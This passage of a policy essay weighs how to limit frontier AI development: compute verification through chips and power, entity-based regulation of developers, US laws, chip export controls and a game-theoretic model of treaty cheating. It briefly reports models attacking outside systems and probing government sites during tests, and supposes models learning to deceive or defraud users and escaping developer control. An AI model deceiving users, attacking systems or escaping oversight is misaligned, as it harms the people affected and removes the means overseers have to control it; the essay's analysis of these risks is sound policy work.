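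Ferguson argues that China should want to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. But he also says the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until its forces had caught up, which gives some reason to doubt his argument. A Chinese government could likewise think a limit would make its inferiority permanent. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, share Ferguson's view that AI could greatly increase a state's power, but they draw the opposite conclusion about arms control.

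Other proposals would stop development directly. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the journalist Garrison Lovely wants the United States to ban any training run larger than those that produced the models in the Hugging Face incident, and to seek a verified agreement with China. Developers could keep existing models and improve them with better methods, as long as they didn't use more compute. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a particular model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it sets no general cap. Officials would have to recognise the risk in time, which is difficult if the danger comes from something the model will learn later in training.

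Limits on development can also concentrate power. Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams as the most helpful way to reduce their number, but a merged project answers to fewer people. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats concentration of power as one of the main ways international restraint could do more harm than good. Ferguson's plan would reserve the most capable models for two governments and a few companies. Amodei's plan would concentrate power less because it would slow all the frontier companies without excluding any.

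### Checking a limit through chips and power

A shared limit relieves the pressure only if each party can tell that the others are keeping it. Koonin says they can't, because AI development has no "unique observable footprint". His example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on a rented cluster of chips.

The arithmetic supports him on that example. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. With 15 trillion tokens, the total is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 2,000 chips would finish in three months. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 3 megawatts (MW), as many ordinary computing centres do.

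But his example is far from the frontier and below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the threshold in the California and New York statutes, would occupy about 290,000 of the same chips for 100 days and draw around 400 MW. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 MW, close to the average demand of 800,000 American homes. A site of this size needs high-voltage lines or its own power station, along with cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Residents notice such projects too. Ferguson cites a Data Center Watch count showing that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 of them, worth $156 billion, in 2025.

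A rented cluster also leaves records, because cloud companies bill customers for how many chips they use and for how long. A government could require these companies to verify the identity of large customers and report unusually large jobs. This would work for clouds in its own territory or that of its allies, but not for a foreign state that ran its own data centres and kept the records secret.

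Verifying a treaty would have to begin at the chip factory. Chip makers would record the serial number and first buyer of every advanced chip, and each later owner would report its location and any resale. Operators of large sites would declare how many chips they held and what large jobs they ran. Inspectors would compare these declarations with factory records, satellite images and electricity use, and then visit the sites. This is conceivable because the supply chain is concentrated, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes that concentration as a significant source of leverage. Ferguson explains that China is still exposed to such leverage because, lacking extreme ultraviolet machines, it can't make advanced chips cheaply or in large numbers. The leverage would weaken if China learned to do so.

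Once inside, inspectors would have to determine what the chips were doing. During pre-training, chips across the whole cluster constantly exchange results, whereas small groups of chips can answer customers' questions independently, so measuring network traffic can help distinguish the two. Post-training is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a model that learns by trial and error also spends much of its time producing answers. An operator could therefore claim to be serving customers while improving the model.

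The hardest requirement is finding nearly all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million, so the 290,000 in the example are about 1.4% of the total, assuming all the chips are of similar power. To rule out a single hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the world's stock. A cheat willing to wait a year would need only about 80,000 chips, or 0.4% of the total. Nobody has shown that governments could account for close to 98%, even with factory records and satellites.

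Koonin's premise is therefore wrong about the largest training runs, which have an obvious physical footprint. He seems to partly accept this when he recommends securing the "supply chains" on which American AI depends, since governments can monitor a supply chain that one of them can secure. His claim that outsiders can't tell what a data centre is being used for is more convincing. Finding the building is also of limited use if the state refuses to admit inspectors, though that obstacle is political and applies to all arms control. A verified cap on very large runs looks achievable among governments that agree to inspection, but enforcing one against a secretive state with a large hidden stock of chips does not.

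Checking compliance with Amodei's waiting period requires someone inside the company, because satellites and power meters can't show whether engineers are using a new model to write the code for its successor. This is why his evaluators matter so much to the rest of his plan. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect their trade secrets. If the companies still withhold access when a competitor's government wants to check on them, an international version of the waiting period will be very hard to verify.

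### Smaller models, better methods and dispersed training

The most serious technical objection to a compute limit is that developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than the model in Koonin's example. The cluster needed for a 100-day run would shrink from about 29,000 chips, which inspectors could easily find, to about 1,100, which they would probably miss.

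Supporters can reply that the threshold should fall as methods improve. Lowering it keeps the limit effective for longer but covers more organisations each year. At 1,000 chips, it would cover some universities and many ordinary businesses. The measure would then no longer affect only a few organisations, which is one of its main attractions.

They also reply that a limit on the leaders would slow the followers, because followers can distil the leaders' models and researchers test many new methods in large experiments that a cap would restrict. This is plausible, but no one knows how large the effect would be. Ferguson cites an estimate by Anthropic that open-weight and foreign models would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. That estimate is for a world in which the leaders keep advancing, so followers might take longer under a cap. Even so, it suggests that a limit on the largest runs would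 delay the spread of a dangerous capability by years at most.

Amodei tries to avoid the problem by setting thresholds for capability instead of compute. A small, efficient model with dangerous skills would then count as dangerous. But developers can test only a model they have at least partly trained, so the rule may take effect too late. If the law covered only companies already at the frontier, it would also miss a small company that reached the threshold with a clever method.

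A cap on training runs also doesn't cover the computing that models do when people use them. A government could instead limit how many chips one organisation operates. That would cover both, but it would also restrict ordinary service to customers, which most supporters of development limits want to avoid.

Finally, a developer could divide its training among many sites. If it spread the 290,000 chips over thirty buildings, each would draw about 13 or 14 MW and look much like any other medium-sized data centre. Links between distant sites carry far less data than the cables inside one, which slows training. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train separately and combining the results at intervals, though this is usually less efficient. A satellite search for very large buildings would miss these sites. The developer would still need to buy just as many chips, however,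 so a register that tracked chips from the factory could still expose it. The obvious way to evade the register would be to use chips sold before it existed.

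## The case for regulating the developer

A developer can shrink a training run or spread it over many buildings, but a company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI is hard to hide. In their July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose what they call entity-based regulation, which would apply frontier AI law to such companies instead of to particular models or uses. They would keep some rules on models and uses, but they don't think lawmakers have to choose between the two to prevent harm from the most advanced systems.

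### Why uses and models are poor targets

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of an onerous use rule is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger businesses using AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that it covered many small steps towards the final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company might have needed an assessment to draft a job description with a chatbot, or to advertise the job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This is a good argument against HB 1709 but a weaker one against use rules in general. A bill that covered only software making the final decision would avoid most of the paperwork, and loose definitions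 could make rules on developers just as onerous.

The stronger argument for regulating the developer is that rules on use miss some dangers. A model may learn during training to deceive people, and a bank that later uses it usually cannot detect or correct the fault, so a rule about the bank's conduct would not help. The model may even defraud the bank itself.

Rules that apply to a model once it passes a threshold have a different weakness. Training compute is an increasingly poor proxy for danger, so a law could base the threshold on dangerous abilities instead. But a developer could then escape regulation by not looking for those abilities, since the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about frontier models.

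Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government may steal an unpublished training method, or an employee may sabotage a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models. One is a very capable agent that has no dangerous biological information, and the other is much weaker but trained on data about biological weapons. Each might pass its own tests, but the two could be dangerous together. Only a rule about the company's activities as a whole would cover the combination.

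Supporters of regulating the developer compare AI developers to banks. What a manufacturer does after selling a drug doesn't normally make the drug more dangerous, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become unsafe overnight if its internal controls fail, so American regulators also supervise the bank itself. They see frontier AI as closer to banking because developers keep changing their systems and outsiders keep finding ways around the safeguards.

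### Which companies to cover

The sample statute in the Carnegie paper uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion. It covers anyone who spent more than that on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a company's duties could begin before it trains its first model. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers, and expect that group to change more slowly than the models do.

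State laws use compute and revenue instead. Each measure covers a different set of companies.

| Trigger | Example | Who may escape | Who may be covered needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP (California, New York) | The developer of a small model that does most of its calculation when used | In later years, companies far behind the frontier |
| Annual revenue | $500 million (California and New York, for the heavier duties) | A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell | A large conglomerate with one unremarkable model |
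| Annual research spending | $1 billion (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | A small company that adapts a powerful open-weight model | A company that spends heavily and achieves little |

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. On the chips in the earlier examples, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost about $35 million four years later. The sponsors of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, addressed this by adding a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million.

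Developers may also try to evade thresholds. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, cite the rule that American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000. Many customers responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. A developer could similarly divide its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be easy to spot among so few firms.

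That deals with subsidiaries, but a company's coverage could still depend on how its spending is counted. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips. If the law counts the whole price in the year of purchase, the company is covered. If the law spreads the cost over five years, the chips add only $600 million a year, and the company may not be covered. Legislators would have to settle such questions just as they do for compute, though accountants have much more practice measuring spending.

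### What covered companies would owe

The paper doesn't settle which duties developers would have. Under the lightest rules, companies would disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities they found. Koonin's confidential developer records would also fit here. A stricter law might require a risk management plan, outside auditors, or a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest option Ball and Ramakrishnan mention is to treat developers like nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection. If a company needed such a licence to train better models, the rule would limit development. A legislature that chooses to regulate developers therefore still has to decide how far to slow their work.

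Regulating the developer simplifies disclosure. A law that requires a report on each new model must define what counts as new, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. A law aimed at the company can require regular reports on everything the company is training, storing or running, plus a report whenever it makes a decision likely to substantially increase capability or risk.

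### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a model threshold to impose duties on companies. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model must publish a report when releasing it. They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report dangers, and a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

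New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought its compute and revenue thresholds into line with California's. The act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws and describes their requirements as largely shared.

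None of those shared requirements slows training. A company needs staff to write the documents and may have to hold a release until its report is ready, but it can train the next model in the meantime without anyone's permission. The California law can slow a company indirectly, because breaking a published safety plan is a violation. A company that has promised to finish certain tests before using a model internally must therefore wait for the results, though companies can avoid this delay by promising less.

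### The federal position

The federal government has so far asked developers to cooperate. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme as authority for compulsory licences. It also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order therefore enforces a rule on use but leaves developers free to decline to give access. The White House accord of September is also voluntary.

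OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to be tested before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would do the testing. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also proposes annual audits, protection of model weights and liability for severe harms.

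Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks the deadline has the wrong default, because an untested model would go on sale if CAISI were overworked. She suggests a limited extension instead. She also points out that liability does not undo a catastrophe. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release, as it can with aircraft. Even that proposal would regulate release but not training.

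The blueprint's duty to report incidents covers "deployed models". If that means released models, the duty would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened a month later during internal testing. The blueprint also provides for periodic outside assessments of internal use, but the assessors may learn of an attack long after it happens.

US Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main duties as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and checks by independent organisations. The sponsors introduced a narrower version, the Frontier Act, on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan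 AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

The Frontier Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers with the highest revenue and spending would also need continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations, according to a summary on the bill tracker BillTrack50. Only the government's emergency power to suspend a model could stop development directly.

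The bill also divides AI regulation between Congress and the states. It would stop states from adding to developers' duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would preserve their rules for businesses and people who use AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that a three-year ban would prevent states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The head of a technology trade group replied that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses.

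The bill was still pending in early December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass it before 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House and unfinished bills lapse. Trahan has outlined a version that would let stronger state laws survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would also require disclosure and audits of AI that helps build new AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

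### Developers abroad

An American duty doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in the United States. How much this matters depends on how heavily the duty burdens the developers it does bind. If a developer employed 100 people on compliance at $500,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year. That is 5% of the budget that triggers coverage in the Carnegie paper, and a much smaller share of the largest companies' budgets. A month of testing delays a release, but researchers can keep working in the meantime. A nuclear-style licence could delay a company far longer.

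Some duties also help a country against its rivals. Requiring a company to guard its weights and training methods makes them harder to steal, and theft is one of the quickest ways for a competitor to catch up. Governments can also set conditions on the systems they buy. OpenAI would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised evaluation, whoever built them. These measures don't constrain a foreign army or someone who downloads a foreign open-weight model, so the objection remains serious for any duty that would slow a company down.

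### Capability added after training

Another objection is that developers cannot test for abilities that other people add later. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) divides these added abilities into three kinds. A user can give the model more computing power when it answers. A business can add scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and coordinates its work on a long task. Someone with restricted assets can combine them with the model, as a government could with secret data on pathogens.

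Examples suggest that the gains from building scaffolds around a model can be large. An open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters performed as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, when it used a new method of combining its own answers. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool and used it for cyber espionage. Once somebody publishes a scaffold, others can copy it freely.

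This is a serious problem for a law that relies on one test before release, but less so for regulation of the company, which can continue after release. A developer that runs a closed-weight model on its own computers can watch for misuse, repeat its tests when new methods appear, and close accounts. Goemans and colleagues would also place duties on businesses whose scaffolding greatly increases a model's abilities, and explore monitoring by cloud companies, though they doubt this would be legal or commercially viable on a large scale. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if responsibility moved to its customers, but they want these measures to supplement tests of models rather than replace them.

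Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that many of the most impressive scaffolds use models at or near the frontier, which gives the developer continuing influence over what others can build. That influence largely disappears when the weights are public. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many models behind the frontier. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and think strict rules on possessing and using powerful models might become necessary, at some risk to personal liberty.

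### Who sets the standards

Large developers may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Khan worries less about a statute's text than about the tests used to apply it, because there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much an AI contributes to building its successor. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop these measurements with the companies it measures. If those companies help decide what counts as dangerous, even a neutrally worded law could end up enforcing their preferences.

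A high threshold protects small companies from the cost of compliance, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, but a growing company has to pay for audits and evaluations just as it starts to challenge the leaders. How much this protects incumbents would depend on where the threshold is set and who pays.

Khan recommends published methods, independent checks on them, and a public body with the final say. She also suggests that the government conduct the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier laboratories and a private auditor depends on the company that pays it. This would remove one conflict of interest, but the government would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers. Even Toner and Fist's workshops had technical contributors from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Conflict-of-interest rules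 and waiting periods before staff move between the government and developers would help, but they would also make recruiting harder.

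## Whether competition defeats limits on development but not rules on use

A reporting duty is a small burden for a large developer, so the developer gains little by breaking it to keep up with a rival. Koonin argues that limits on development are different because whoever breaks one gains so much that competition will defeat any such limit. The events of 2026 test this argument only in part. Companies and governments abandoned some limits and kept others for a few weeks. No rival companies or governments agreed on a cap, so there is no record of the arrangement that supporters of development limits most want.

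### Promises that companies made alone

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version without the pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

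Competition defeated this promise, but the promise bound only one company. Anthropic's new wording fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader is only as careful as its lead allows. The reversal is good evidence against relying on one-sided promises, but much weaker evidence against a limit on every developer, which would remove the disadvantage that led Anthropic to change its policy.

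Six months later Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work anyway, after their models had attacked outside systems during tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training. It held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

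OpenAI stopped again in September after further incidents. This time it said it would pause training, evaluation and tool-using work for its most capable models. It would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the next version of Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

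These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a time without its rivals' agreement. Shelving a product is a sacrifice when competitors keep selling theirs. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and for how long, and the public mostly has to take their word for how much work stopped. They also had selfish reasons to pause, since an agent that escapes from a test can harm its developer. A delay of a few weeks barely changes a company's competitive position, so it is weak evidence of whether the same company would accept a cap for several years.

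The White House accord of 29 September doesn't test the question either. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It sets duties for developers but no cap on development, so whether the companies keep it won't show whether a development limit can survive competition.

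### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, far longer than any company has paused AI development. The controls depend on compliance by chip makers, data-centre operators and third countries, all of which lose business by complying. They don't depend on compliance by China, which never agreed to them. The controls are also a way of competing, since their purpose is to preserve the American lead.

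According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. A Chinese developer could still rent chips in a data centre elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions (BIS, 2026).

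According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre serving a company from China or another restricted country, and that this company will have access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, 750 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need almost 400 times as many chips over the same period. The rule adds together the capacity of sites that share a workload, so a developer could not stay under the licensing limit by splitting such a run across several hundred sites with 700 rented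 chips each.

The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. Operators that serve restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters now need licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which select the products or posts a person sees. Officials enforcing this development limit must therefore find out what a customer does with rented chips, just as they would under a use rule.

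BIS needed the new rule because the old controls had gaps, but that doesn't mean they failed. Ferguson and Mint report that China still lags in both chips and models, though nobody has established how much of that lag the controls caused.

The American government has also loosened the controls itself. It allows some chip sales to China under licence, including sales of Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said in November that he wanted China to receive only "older chips". He justified selling any at all by saying that the Chinese would otherwise "make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

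His cabinet is divided. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish. BIS belongs to Lutnick's department, but according to its announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the new rule. Competition has therefore led the government both to permit sales, in order to keep a market, and to tighten the rules on renting, in order to stay ahead of China.

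In January 2025, the Biden administration published an earlier and broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in the November rule. The repeal reflects a change of government and policy, and provides no evidence of how well worldwide licensing would have worked.

China may still make the controls costly. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire that month, as scheduled.

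### What the United States and China have agreed

China announced a dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the United States had issued no similar statement. Bessent said at the time that he doubted there would be talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

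The US and Chinese governments formally established the dialogue when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The fact sheet also announced a communication channel for AI incidents but did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

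Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. According to the Treasury's text, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other to serious incidents. He added that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

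After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he told a reporter that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A cap on frontier development could easily destroy that much.

The two governments have never agreed to slow down, so competition has not defeated such an agreement. Koonin could reply that they haven't agreed because each expects the other to cheat. This is plausible, and the American statements support it. But the Soviet Union also refused to discuss nuclear limits, as Ferguson describes, and eventually agreed to several treaties. The lack of a cap after a few months of talks doesn't show that one is impossible.

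### When a rule survives rivalry

Game theory offers a way to reason about a cap that nobody has tried. Suppose two rivals agree on a rule and each decides every round, perhaps every year, whether to comply. If both comply, each receives a payoff of R. If both cheat, each receives a smaller payoff, P. A rival that cheats while the other complies receives T, which is larger than R. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much each rival cares about the next round compared with this one. If one rival cheats, the other detects it with probability q each round, and once it does, cooperation ends for good.

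Cheating once gains T − R immediately. A cheat who is caught then receives P instead of R in every later round, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Compliance pays if the chance of being caught, multiplied by this loss, is at least as large as the gain:

q × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Rearranging gives the detection rate that the rule needs:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/[δ(R − P)]

The same condition also rules out cheating in every round until the other party notices.

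Suppose δ = 0.9, R = 3 and P = 1. A cheat who is caught then loses 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18. If T is 5, cheating gains 2, so a detection rate of 2/18, or about 0.11, is enough to deter it. If T is 15, cheating gains 12 and the required rate rises to about 0.67. At T = 21 the gain equals the loss, so detection would have to be certain, and above 21 even certain detection can't deter cheating.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these payoffs for AI.

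| Assumption | Detection rate needed if T = 5 | Detection rate needed if T = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| The parties care less about the future (δ = 0.8) | 0.25 | No rate is enough |
| False accusations end cooperation with 5% probability each round | 0.21 | No rate is enough |
| A cheat who is caught still receives 2 a round | 0.22 | No rate is enough |
| A cheat who is caught still receives 3 a round | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

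A president about to leave office or a company about to run out of money may care little about the agreement's future. False accusations can also weaken an agreement, because a party that expects it to collapse has less reason to keep it. If inspectors often mistake ordinary computing for a forbidden training run, more aggressive inspection could weaken a cap on training.

In this calculation, the only punishment for cheating is the end of cooperation. Inside a country, courts can also impose penalties. If a court imposed a penalty worth 20 on every cheat who was caught, the total loss would rise from 18 to 38. The detection rate needed for T = 15 would fall from 0.67 to 0.32, and even T = 25 would require only 0.58. Court penalties are the main reason a government can restrain rival companies more easily than rival governments can restrain each other.

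The penalty has to be large, however. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties. That may be enough to get a company to publish a report, but it would hardly deter one from breaking a cap that kept it out of a profitable market.

Rival governments can also punish each other, though less reliably. The United States could license chip sales to China only as long as China kept an agreement, and China could do the same with minerals. Each side would then have more to lose by cheating, but the chips would also increase China's ability to cheat before the Americans found out.

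### If the lead is permanent

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for a development limit. Suppose a state cheats, builds a far more capable AI and keeps its advantage after the other side finds out. If it then receives at least as much in every later round as it did under the agreement, the end of cooperation doesn't punish it, so no detection rate can make compliance the better choice.

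American officials talk as though the outcome of the AI race matters more than anything else. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI). Bessent had warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believed this would have little reason to keep a cap on development and would expect its rival to reason the same way.

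The evidence so far points to shorter leads. Mint and Anthropic estimate that rivals would catch up within 18 months at most, so anyone who cheated would soon lose their advantage. But those estimates date from when people still did much of the research. An AI that greatly accelerated the development of its successor might turn a short lead into a lasting one. Nobody knows whether this would happen, and governments may act on the fear that it will.

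Cheating is easier to deter, however, if it could also harm the cheater. Suppose secretly building a powerful model is worth 25 if it succeeds but has a 30% chance of a disaster worth −20 to its owner. The expected value of cheating is then 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 20 = 11.5. In the original example, a detection rate of about 0.47 would be enough to deter this cheating, whereas cheating for a safe prize of 25 could not be deterred. Evidence that AI could escape its developers' control would therefore make a cap easier to sustain, if both governments believed it.

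A penalty that doesn't depend on future cooperation could also work against a competitor with a permanent lead. A court can take away a company's advantage by ordering it to stop using a model or to delete its weights, but no court can do this to China or the United States.

### Why a use can be equally hard to restrain

The condition depends on how much a party gains by cheating, how likely it is to be caught, and what it then loses, whether the rule governs development or use. With the original numbers, a detection rate of 0.5 can deter cheating for any T up to 12, while a rate of 0.1 can deter it only for T up to 4.8. A cap on very large training runs could therefore be more stable than a ban on using AI for espionage, because large sites are at least visible, whereas spies hide their work and both sides value what their spies steal.

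Domestic use rules often survive competition because breaking them offers modest gains and courts can punish it. A bank that uses an illegally biased lending model may save some money, but it risks lawsuits, and competing banks face the same law. A domestic limit on development, such as Amodei's waiting period, would have similar advantages, although American companies might lose ground to foreign developers.

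Koonin's contrast between feasible rules on use and futile limits on development is partly a contrast between domestic and international rules. A government that can fine a bank for how it uses AI has as little power over a foreign army's use of AI as over a foreign laboratory. Foreign competition is still a stronger objection to a domestic limit on development than to a rule on AI in lending, because foreign lenders operating in the country must obey the lending rule too.

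Some uses of AI are so valuable that a state would be as tempted to break rules against them as to break limits on development. An army that could win by deciding faster would have a strong reason to break the understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions, although Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

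## When permitted and prohibited uses can be told apart

The chance of catching a cheat depends partly on how different the forbidden activity looks from permitted ones. Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart that governments want to keep, so an arms control agreement usually has to distinguish between the two. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, explains why this is easy for some technologies and close to impossible for others.

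### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It has four attributes: physical form, development path, deployment pattern and speed of conversion. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a freighter lacks, whereas some biological agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic. A state can hide a weapons programme inside a civilian one if both need the same equipment and production methods. Observers can tell apart machines that share a technology if they are deployed differently, as when the superpowers buried their missiles in remote silos but launched spacecraft from open pads. If converting a civilian factory to make weapons takes months, other states have time to notice.

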